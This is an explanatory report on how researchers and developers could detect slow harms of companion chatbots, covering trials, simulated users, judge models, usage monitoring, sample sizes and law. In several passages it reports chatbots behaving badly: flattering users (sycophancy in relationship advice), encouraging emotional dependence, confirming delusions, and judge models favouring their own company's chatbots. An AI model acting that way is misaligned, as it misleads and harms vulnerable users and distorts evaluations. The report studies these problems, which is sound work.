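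Trials also often exclude people with serious mental illness. This protects them from harm during the trial, but they can still use the chatbot outside it. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have severe depression, and the chatbot makes their symptoms 10 points worse but has no effect on anyone else. A trial that excludes them will correctly find no effect on its participants, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe for all users.

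Long studies of gambling and gaming have included these groups. The Canadian cohort contained 2,710 people with a major mental disorder, and several of the gaming cohorts began with children of 12 or 13. But those studies only observed what people were already doing, and an experiment that told a depressed 15-year-old to confide in a chatbot every day for six months would be much harder to justify.

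Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomising a change that is likely to help. They could take teenagers who already use a companion chatbot and give a random half a version that ends conversations at bedtime or encourages them to contact a friend. If that half sleeps better or feels less lonely than the other half, the usual version was worse in that respect, and nobody had to start using a chatbot for the study.

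The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a study that uses it needs someone qualified to read the answers promptly and be ready to act. An independent committee should also check interim results and be able to stop the trial if it seems to be harming participants.

Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to join a study that requires a parent's signature, and they may have the most serious problems. Conversation logs can contain suicidal thoughts or details of abuse, so before participants share anything, researchers should tell them who will read it and when they would break confidentiality. For many questions, daily totals of use and a short questionnaire would be enough, without collecting the conversations.

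## Can simulated users reveal slow harms before release?

Researchers can use simulated teenagers for some experiments that would be too risky to run on real ones. In a user simulation, a language model plays a user with a history and a changing state of mind. The chatbot under test talks to this user over many simulated days, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the chatbot's replies. A developer could run such a test before each release.

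### How a simulated month works

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation called TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), which tested six models on invented users in four age groups, from 3 to 29 years old. Each age group had six risks of its own, 24 in all, such as letting a small child believe that the chatbot is alive. Each risk had three personas, with low, moderate and high psychological vulnerability. Every model talked to every persona for 30 simulated days, giving 432 trials (6 models × 24 risks × 3 personas) and 12,960 simulated days of conversation.

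A simulated day has four steps:

1. A scriptwriter model drafts three events that could happen to the user, and a partly random process picks one.
2. Another model turns the user's psychological state into an inner monologue. The state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety.
3. An actor model reads the monologue and three memories of earlier days, then talks to the chatbot for up to seven turns.
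4. A director model reads the conversation and moves each number up or down by at most 0.2. A user whose separation anxiety was 0.5 can start the next day at 0.7, but not at 0.9.

The judge, GPT-4.1, gave each day a score from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). For example, if a small child offers the chatbot a hamburger, saying it was delicious scores 1, while gently explaining that it runs on electricity scores 3. When a day scored 0 or 1, the judge also looked for earlier replies that had led to the problem and took a point off the days when they occurred.

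### What TSJ found

The main measure is the share of trials whose running average is still at least as high as their first-day score:

*R*(*t*) = 100 × (trials whose average over days 1 to *t* is at least their day-1 score) / (all trials)

This share starts at 100%. The area under the curve is its average height over the 30 days, so it is lower when more trials fall below their first score or fall sooner. By day 30, the share ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety. They recommend simulating at least 20 days, or 140 turns, because the average curve fell by only 1.4 percentage points after day 20.

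Shen and colleagues also found that the most vulnerable personas did not always get the worst replies. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored lower with moderately vulnerable personas than with highly vulnerable ones. All six models kept appropriate boundaries around intimacy with adolescents least well when the persona was moderately vulnerable. The researchers suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards, while gradual boundary-testing does not. This is plausible and worth testing further, but all six models were tested with the same invented teenager, so the result may depend on how the researchers wrote that character.

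The areas under the curve are weaker evidence. They were 53.6 for low vulnerability, 52.9 for moderate and 56.5 for high, with 144 trials each. A share near 50% based on 144 trials has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

### Could chance produce the same decline?

A trial that starts with the top score of 4 falls below its baseline after a single imperfect day and can never recover, because no later score can exceed 4. The share can therefore fall even if the chatbot never gets worse. Here are two invented chatbots whose daily scores vary at random around an unchanging average:

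| Day | Scores 4 on 90% of days and 3 on the rest | Scores 3 on half of days, 2 on a quarter and 4 on a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 69% |
| 5 | 69% | 57% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 22% | 53% |
| 30 | 14% | 53% |

The first chatbot is nearly perfect but appears to deteriorate badly. The second chatbot's curve is much like TSJ's, falling steeply at first and then levelling off. Its area is 55.5, within the range for the three personas, and its share falls by only 0.6 points after day 20.

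The measure cannot rule out that the declines in TSJ were random, though this doesn't prove that they were. The plateau also doesn't show that 20 days are enough, because a running average barely moves once it contains many days and can hide a late deterioration. If a trial starts at 3, averages 3.5 for 20 days and then drops to 2.1 for the last ten, its overall average is still 3.03, so it counts as having kept its baseline.

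A simple check is to compare the average daily score in the first week with the average in the last week. Researchers could also shuffle the 30 scores within each trial thousands of times, redrawing the curve each time. If order doesn't matter, the real curve will look like the shuffled ones. If chatbots get worse over time, first days will tend to be among the best, and the real curve will be lower than almost all of the shuffled ones.

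Even a real decline in the chatbot's replies could have a cause other than the shared history, because the user's state and the day's events also change. To isolate the effect of the history, researchers could give the chatbot the same day-25 scene twice, once with its memories of the previous 24 days and once as a first meeting. They should repeat both versions many times, since TSJ ran each combination of model, risk and persona only once. If the replies are worse only when the chatbot has the memories, the history is the cause.

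The comparison between age groups has two further problems:

| Age group | Average score | Area under the curve | Model playing the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3 | GPT-4o |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5 | Qwen-Max |
| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3 | Llama-4-Maverick |
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1 | GPT-4o |

Shen and colleagues interpret the low area for adolescents as a sign that their risks take longest to appear. But the groups with higher average scores have lower areas, as one would expect if trials that start near the top have further to fall. They also conclude that chatbots are least safe for the youngest and oldest groups. GPT-4o played the user in those two groups but not the others, so the difference could come from the actor model. Having each actor model play all four ages would show whether it does.

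### What happens to a simulated user is an assumption

Simulations can find faults in a chatbot's behaviour. For example, a chatbot that tells a five-year-old it may starve has given a bad reply even if the child is simulated. But simulations cannot show that a real user would become lonelier, because a simulated user's loneliness is a number that another language model adjusts based on its prediction of what would happen.

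*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) shows how much the expectations built into a simulation can matter. In all ten of its simulated classrooms, students became more dependent on AI when the chatbot affirmed whatever they told it. But the classrooms shared the same assumptions, so their matching results are weaker evidence than ten separate studies of real pupils would be. The simulation generated repeat conversations from one fixed text about dependence, and a label describing the type of exchange influenced how the model updated the students' states. The paper warns that its numbers do not measure effects on people.

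A test of AI therapists had a similar problem. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with alcohol use disorder over four weekly sessions. A language model also invented what happened to the patients between sessions. The study compared four chatbots, including Character.AI's "Psychologist", with a deliberately harmful chatbot and a government self-help booklet. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide before the rest.

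The harmful chatbot lost every patient after one session, so the test could detect extreme malpractice. Among the other treatments, the booklet had the most adverse outcomes, with 489 compared with 217 for ChatGPT without special instructions. It seems unlikely that a booklet does more than twice as much damage as a chatbot. Without an untreated group, we can't tell whether the booklet made patients worse or they would have deteriorated in the simulation anyway. Across all treatments except the harmful chatbot, 13 of 150 courses ended in suicide within a month, which is an implausibly high rate.

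Nine reviewers with clinical experience or knowledge had rated the realism of the simulated patients at 3.77 out of 5 and that of the events between sessions at 4.27. Each story could be believable by itself even though the overall rates were not. Asking experts whether transcripts look realistic is therefore not enough to validate a simulation.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

The most direct comparison comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment, using that person's profile. Another model rated how both groups wrote, on scales from 1 to 10:

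| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Agreeing with and praising the chatbot | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeating their own profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, especially when they discussed emotional wellbeing. A simulation with such users could miss the unusual people who are most at risk.

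For slow harms, the most important difference between real and simulated users is how they respond to the chatbot. When a chatbot sought a relationship more strongly, real users did so more in their next message, and the chatbot then responded in kind. Simulated users sought a relationship strongly whatever the chatbot did. If attachment grows through mutual encouragement, a simulation with such users would miss the process it was built to study. These conversations lasted only a few minutes. Newer models may simulate people better, but TSJ used GPT-4o for half of its age groups.

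Simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the real participants did, but they picked a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

A simulated user's persona may also drift. *TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated users seemed non-human and found inconsistent personas at rates of 38% to 46% for Gemini and Doubao models. If a shy persona becomes outgoing by day 20, the chatbot's score may change for that reason alone. TSJ's memories and limits on daily change should reduce drift, but they cannot make the initial persona accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models asked to play people from a demographic group may rely on stereotypes, that long simulations can become unrealistic, and that a simulation cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

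Training the simulator on real conversations may help. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) does this and gives each persona secrets that it shares only if the chatbot earns its trust. When the researchers shuffled the chatbot's moves, those moves became less closely linked to what the simulated user disclosed, which is evidence that the simulated user was responding to the chatbot and not following a script. But only 2.28% of the turns in the real data showed deep disclosure that a chatbot had earned, so the researchers had to add synthetic examples, and the simulator's behaviour in close relationships is partly based on these. The test is also limited to one session of 20 turns, in which none of the 28 models came close to earning the deepest level of trust.

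### Can the judge be trusted?

Three experts rescored 100 of TSJ's conversations without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores agreed well with the judge's, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. This supports the scores for individual episodes, but it doesn't test whether the judge correctly identified which earlier reply caused a later problem.

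Judge models can also give higher scores to chatbots from their own company. In CompanionBench, the difference was about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so Liu and colleagues used judges from three companies and adjusted for each judge's strictness. TSJ's judge came from OpenAI, as did two of the six models it scored, including GPT-5, which ranked first. That ranking may be right, but a second judge from another company would make it more convincing.

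### Checking simulations against real histories

Other tests have begun to examine how well chatbots handle long relationships. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes one called ANCHOR, which used 2,008 conversations and 27 personas to test whether a companion stays in character. The companions' recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three types of memory tested, but this result doesn't show whether the forgetting harms users.

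To validate a simulated user, researchers need real conversations that continue for months. *RealCompanion* provides every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over such periods. Ten people are too few to represent companion users in general, but their histories can expose obvious errors, such as a simulated user who talks every day when real people take long breaks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. A good simulator should reproduce this more specific pattern without having it specified in advance.

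Comparisons of simulated and real users should cover the order of events as well as averages. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) labels each message by how personal it is and compares the sequences of labels with those in 1,300 human conversations about emotional support. The help seekers in those conversations had a median of only 13 turns each and were talking to people, so validating a simulated month would require longer chatbot histories. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts real and simulated users' actions into clusters to compare the whole range of behaviour, which could reveal whether the simulation is missing rare kinds of user.

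Researchers could give a simulator the first month of a person's chat history, let it continue the relationship, and compare the result with what that person actually did. But matching people's messages would not show that the simulator predicts their loneliness. To test that, researchers would also need real users' answers to repeated loneliness questionnaires.

A stricter test would simulate a randomised trial before its results are public, so that the simulator cannot have learned them in training. If a simulator correctly predicted the results of several new trials, including surprises like the UK trial's peak in attachment at a moderate dose, its predictions about chatbots not yet tested on people would deserve some trust. Until a simulator passes this test, a good score in a simulation does not justify failing to monitor real users after release.

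## How could developers and outside researchers track slow harms in real use?

AI companies already hold the long chat histories that simulations try to imitate. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both used theirs to study emotional conversations. Most of these studies count conversations without following the users over time, so they can show how common a worrying kind of conversation is but not whether anyone is getting worse.

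### Following heavy users for three months

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 automatic classifiers. Each uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on over 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. For the users they followed over time, they kept only the answers, linked to each account.

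These were heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. People joined the group on the first day their voice messages put them among the top 1,000 users and stayed in it until the study ended. About 6,000 of them held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the researchers analysed. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line through these shares.

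Most people's trend lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. Emotional use was also concentrated among a few people. Most heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden these people.

Some of the rising lines could be due to chance. Suppose a user has three conversations a day on 14 days spread evenly over three months, and every conversation has a 30% chance of triggering a classifier. The underlying rate never changes, but for about one such user in six, the fitted line would rise by 23 percentage points or more. A growth curve model would help, because it estimates how much of the variation between users' slopes is noise.

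The downward trends are also hard to interpret. People entered the study on an unusually busy day, and if they were also unusually emotional that day, some of the later decline was a return to normal.

The researchers also surveyed users, but only once, in November 2024. They received 4,076 responses, and for around 400 people they could compare the answers with the classifiers' results. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests the classifiers detect something real. But the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the voice users it was meant to reach.

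### Counting conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people are attached each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to 62 million, if they are different people every week. In the gambling cohorts, rates stayed stable while many of the people affected changed, so the true figure could be well above 1.2 million. OpenAI could check by counting how many of the accounts it flagged this week were also flagged last month.

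OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. That is a change in the chatbot's behaviour, but it doesn't show that users became less reliant.

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional or personal, and less than 0.5% as companionship or role-play. People's language became slightly more positive during these conversations, but Anthropic says it lacked data on long-term effects and did not analyse individual users. It also points out that people often describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later, which could explain the change.

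Newer figures are higher, mostly because they measure something broader. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their own life. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that nearly half of those ChatGPT chats, which make up about 15% of the total, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. These figures come from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Someone asking whether to accept a job is seeking life advice but not companionship, so the figures of 2.9%, 6% and 15% do not show a trend.

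The 2026 Anthropic study shows how quickly monitoring can change a product. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic built training scenarios around the situations that caused this. In a test on difficult real conversations, its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as the previous model when the topic was relationships. Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training data, because many other things had changed between the two models.

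However, the study discarded the information most useful for tracking slow harms. Anthropic began with a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops a few frequent users from dominating the results, but it also removes the record of repeated use, which cumulative effects depend on.

### Is the rate of harmful conversations rising?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to look for a trend. It uses "disempowerment" for conversations that lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. The study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.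 About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using over 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But users may have become more willing to reveal vulnerability, or different people may have started rating conversations. New versions of Claude may also have contributed.

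Tracking the same accounts over time would distinguish between some of these explanations. If the rate rose among people who had used Claude throughout the year, new users could not explain the whole increase. If it rose only because new users had more of these conversations, a cumulative effect on long-term users would be less likely.

The measure of actual harm also counts harm only if signs of it appear in the same conversation. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Someone who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote, regrets it a week later and says so in a new conversation would not be counted.

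The check on the classifier was also lenient. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". For rare, severe cases, it would be more useful to know how many the classifier misses and how many of its severe ratings are wrong.

Developers can't rely on user ratings alone to detect these harms. Conversations with moderate or severe problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief.

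The published measures can detect different kinds of change:

| Measure | Change it can detect | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier results linked to accounts | How one person talks to the chatbot | Loneliness or harm that the person never mentions |
| Weekly rate of attachment | How common attachment is that week | Whether the same people stay attached |
| Share of conversations seeking support or advice | What people use the chatbot for | Effects on the users |
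| Rate of disempowering conversations | How conversations go | Consequences that appear in later conversations |
| Repeated surveys linked to accounts | Loneliness and problematic use in one person | Changes in people who stop answering |

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic studies used the last of these for ordinary users, although the technology for connecting conversations exists. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests that spread the signs across conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for these acute dangers, not for emotional reliance.

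### How gambling companies flag risky accounts

Online gambling companies have been looking for signs of harm in customers' records for longer. Britain's Gambling Commission requires them to monitor how much customers spend, how their spending changes, how long they gamble, whether they use tools such as deposit limits, and whether they contact the company about their gambling.

Early behavior can help predict later harm. In *How do gamblers start gambling*, Braverman and Shaffer (2012) studied the first month of betting by people who later closed their accounts. One small group bet often and heavily, varied their stakes widely and raised them over the month. About 73% of this group closed their accounts because of gambling problems. That rate applies only to people who closed an account, so it would be lower among all customers who bet this way.

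Chatbot developers could copy the method in *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (Murch, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 9,145 customers of a gambling site about problems in the past year and, with permission, linked the answers to the previous 12 months of account records. Their best model for predicting these answers from the records had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning it would rate a random customer at moderate or high risk as riskier than a random customer at lower risk 84% of the time. How often people bet and how much their betting varied were among the most useful signals.

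This model detected problems that customers already had. To show that it could predict them, the researchers would have to apply it to people without problems and survey them again a year later.

Contacting customers about their spending can change their behaviour. In *Reaching out to big losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,503 of the highest-spending customers of Norway's state gambling company to receive a phone call about their spending, a letter about it, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (the amount bet multiplied by the house's advantage) fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact. The trial measured spending with only one company, so some people may have gambled elsewhere instead.

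A chatbot developer who tried the same thing would have to ask people how they were doing. The developer could not count less use as success, because time with a chatbot is not a loss in the way that money is.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector of a rare problem is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 0.15% of users have an unhealthy attachment, that a detector flags 80% of them (its sensitivity), and that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 users:

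| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy attachment | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| No unhealthy attachment | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,119 | 98,881 | 100,000 |

Only 120 of the 1,119 flags are correct, or about one in nine. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would bring this to only about one in eight, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of unaffected people. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make more than half of the flags correct.

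False alarms also accumulate. If the detector ran every week and its false alarms were random, it would wrongly flag 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same talkative or dramatic people, so it would wrongly flag fewer users overall, but some of them many times.

A second check would reduce the number of false flags. Suppose the developer sends all 1,119 flagged people a short questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others. It would confirm 96 real cases and about 100 false ones, so almost half of the confirmed flags would be right. But the two steps together would miss 54 of the 150 affected people, compared with 30 for the detector alone. Some people would also ignore the questionnaire.

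How accurately a developer needs to flag users depends on what it does after flagging them. Suggesting a break to someone who doesn't need one does little harm, but closing the account of someone who relies on the chatbot for comfort could do a lot of harm.

Small errors can also create false trends. To estimate how common the problem really is, a developer can correct the share of users flagged:

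estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.12% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.15%, the correct rate. Suppose a new model writes in a warmer style, which raises the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. If the developer doesn't notice and keeps using 1%, the estimated rate will jump to 0.28%, even though users haven't changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement matter a lot for rare events, and that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Developers should therefore keep a fixed set of human-labelled conversations, add newly labelled ones after every update, and test the detector on both.

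### A programme that would work

A detector can decide whom to ask, but only repeated measurement of the same people can show whether they are getting worse. A large developer could set up such a study in seven steps:

1. Invite people on the day they sign up, ask for explicit consent, and measure loneliness, social contact and wellbeing before the first conversation.
2. Send one to three questions frequently in the first month and then monthly, with full questionnaires every few months. Link the answers to daily summaries of use, such as minutes, number of sessions, minutes after midnight and the share of emotional conversations.
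3. Over-sample people who may be at higher risk, such as those who start with few friends, and weight the results accordingly.
4. Contact people by email or phone as well as in the app, so that those who quit stay in the study.
5. Randomly assign the features under suspicion, such as messages in which the chatbot says it missed the user, and keep a comparison group without them for at least a year.
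6. Record which model version and settings each person had on each day.
7. Before the study starts, publish the results that would lead to a change in the product.

Companies are more likely to skip the long comparison group than any other step. If a developer tests a feature for two weeks and then gives it to everyone, it loses the comparison group just as slow effects might begin. Participants could use either version for the year and lose little, since the study would withhold only one feature, not the chatbot itself.

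The same idea works for updates. A company could give a new model to a random half of participants in March and to the other half in June. Any difference between the halves in April and May would come from the update rather than the season or longer use. This comparison would make it much easier to interpret distress like that in the Reddit posts about Replika and GPT-5 that Boles described.

The rule for the last step has to account for repeated checks. A researcher who tests the growing data ten times, each time at the usual 5% threshold, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. A threshold of about 1% at each check keeps the overall chance near 5%. The rule could require the company to withdraw a feature if problematic use is higher with it at this stricter threshold. It should also cover what happens if the results are unclear after a year, because otherwise a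 company could run a study that is too small and treat the inconclusive result as evidence of no harm.

Someone other than the product team should apply the rule, such as an independent committee that sees early results the company cannot.

### How many people would it need?

Suppose that 2% of new users develop problematic use within a year, and the developer wants to know whether a feature raises this to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is:

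*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.03, this is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,820 people per group.

Over-sampling high-risk users reduces the number of users a study needs. If a fifth of new users have a 6% risk and the rest have a 1% risk, a sample drawn half from that fifth has an average risk of 3.5%. A feature that multiplies everyone's risk by 1.5 would raise that average to 5.25%.

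The study must also enrol more people than it needs, because some will drop out. In OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, 981 of the 2,539 people who joined (39%) completed it, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. A year-long study with shorter surveys and better follow-up might keep 70% of its participants.

| Sample | Needed at the end, both groups | To enrol if 70% stay | To enrol if 39% stay |
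|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new users | 7,640 | 10,900 | 19,600 |
| Half from the high-risk fifth | 4,280 | 6,100 | 11,000 |

Ten interim checks at the stricter threshold would add about 30% to these figures. Enrolling 10,900 ordinary users would take about 360,000 invitations if only 3% of people accept, the best rate in the study with seven game companies. A university could hardly reach that many new chatbot users, but it is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

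A study of this size, with 3,820 people per group, could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average loneliness if it adjusted for starting scores and those scores correlated at 0.7 with later ones. Researchers would have to decide beforehand whether a difference that small matters.

### What outsiders can do without the company

Outside researchers can run trials without a developer's help. Zhao and colleagues did so with a browser extension, and researchers could run a longer version that asks some people to stop for three months instead of two weeks. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, followed 149 people for five weeks. They encouraged 89 of them to use one of four chatbots for social and emotional conversations, and the other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33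 percentage points in the first group. The study was exploratory, but it covered products from several companies, which a developer's own study rarely does.

Researchers can get usage records through data donation. They have mostly asked each person for one copy of their chat history, but they could ask for a new export every three months and survey the person each time. The exports would show whether people had moved to a different chatbot, if they donated data from both. Participants could run a program on their own computers that turns each export into daily totals, so the researchers would never receive the text.

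The cheapest option may be to add questions to surveys that already follow people over time. The UK's Understanding Society study has interviewed members of the same households every year since 2009, and its questions cover loneliness. Two more questions could cover how often people used a chatbot for company in the past month and whether they had cancelled plans in order to do so. Researchers could then link chatbot use to years of earlier answers, including loneliness scores from before many participants had ever used a chatbot. A new cohort of current users would lack those earlier scores.

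Such surveys would contain few heavy users. If 4% of adults use AI for company every day, as in the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, a survey of 30,000 adults would include about 1,200 of them. That group is large enough to study average changes but too small to study rare harms.

One-off surveys can measure how common AI companionship is. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's Elon University survey (2026) found that about 9% of American adults online considered their AI a friend. Repeating the survey every year with the same wording would show whether such friendships were spreading, but not how they affected people.

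Public posts can give an early warning. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the researchers say their monitoring system could have detected this months before it became a public issue. But a signal is easier to find once everyone knows what to look for. A better test would be to publish the system's warnings as they appear and count how many turn out to be right.

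The researchers also found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 and contrasted this with an OpenAI figure of 1.9%. The two percentages measure different things, because the 1.9%, which Zhao and colleagues also cite, appears to be the share of ChatGPT messages about relationships or personal reflection. People complain about losing what they care about, so complaints will come from attached users far more often than messages do.

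### Privacy, consent and money

Long-term monitoring requires a company to hold more information about its users for longer, which puts their privacy at risk. A file that links someone's depression scores to their late-night use of a romantic chatbot would be very damaging if it leaked. Researchers can reduce the danger by splitting the data. The company would send daily usage totals under a random code, and a university would hold the survey answers. Only a third organisation would be able to connect the code to a name, so the company would not learn which of its customers is depressed.

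Developers can also keep daily totals after deleting the conversations. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends because ordinary ones were no longer available. If Anthropic had kept a monthly count for each consenting user, the researchers could have followed those users even after their private messages were deleted.

A model's estimates of loneliness from what people write can't fully replace surveys. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations that depend on context. They would be especially unreliable here, because a chatbot that encourages people to talk about their feelings would make them look lonelier than one that doesn't.

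Companies already vary features without telling users, but *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Asking for consent may bias the results, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. A developer can check for the first problem by publishing group totals of chatbot use for participants and non-participants. Participants should also be able to leave the study and delete their data without losing access to the chatbot.

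Commercial interests are harder to deal with. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets reward continued conversation even when less would be better for the user. A developer that found harm from its most engaging feature would have to choose between protecting its users and protecting its revenue. It could also avoid finding harm by choosing an insensitive questionnaire or ending the study early, or avoid reporting it by leaving the results unpublished.

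Company research has some value, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published unflattering findings about themselves. But outsiders usually can't check it because they don't have access to the conversations. Outside researchers should therefore hold the survey data and have a contract that lets them publish without the company's approval.

### What the law requires

Recent laws on companion chatbots mostly concern crises and disclosure. Few would produce records of the same people over time:

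| Rule | Main requirement | Longitudinal data? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yearly reports on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Yearly company totals only |
| New York's companion law | Reminders that the chatbot is not human, and a plan for suicidal users | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies must describe how they monitor harm to minors | Only if the companies already have it |
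| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must give approved researchers data on serious risks | Yes, for services it covers |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Companies must assess users' dependence and intervene | Possibly, but inside the company |

California's law took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Operators must send these reports, without personal information, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. If a company's referrals rose from 10,000 to 20,000, readers could not tell whether users were in more distress, the company had twice as many users, or its detector had become more sensitive.

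Since November 2025, New York's law has required companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help. The law does not require them to report results, so researchers would have to measure separately whether the reminders have any effect.

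In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. The answers could reveal unpublished studies, but the commission asked for existing information and did not require any company to start studying its users over time.

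The European rules are the most promising for researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. In principle, they could ask for several years of pseudonymous usage records, with the date of every update to the chatbot.

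The duty applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot may not fit either category, and a companion app with 20 million users worldwide would be too small. Even when the duty applies, researchers can request only data that the company has. If the company never asked users about loneliness, researchers would have to combine its records with their own survey.

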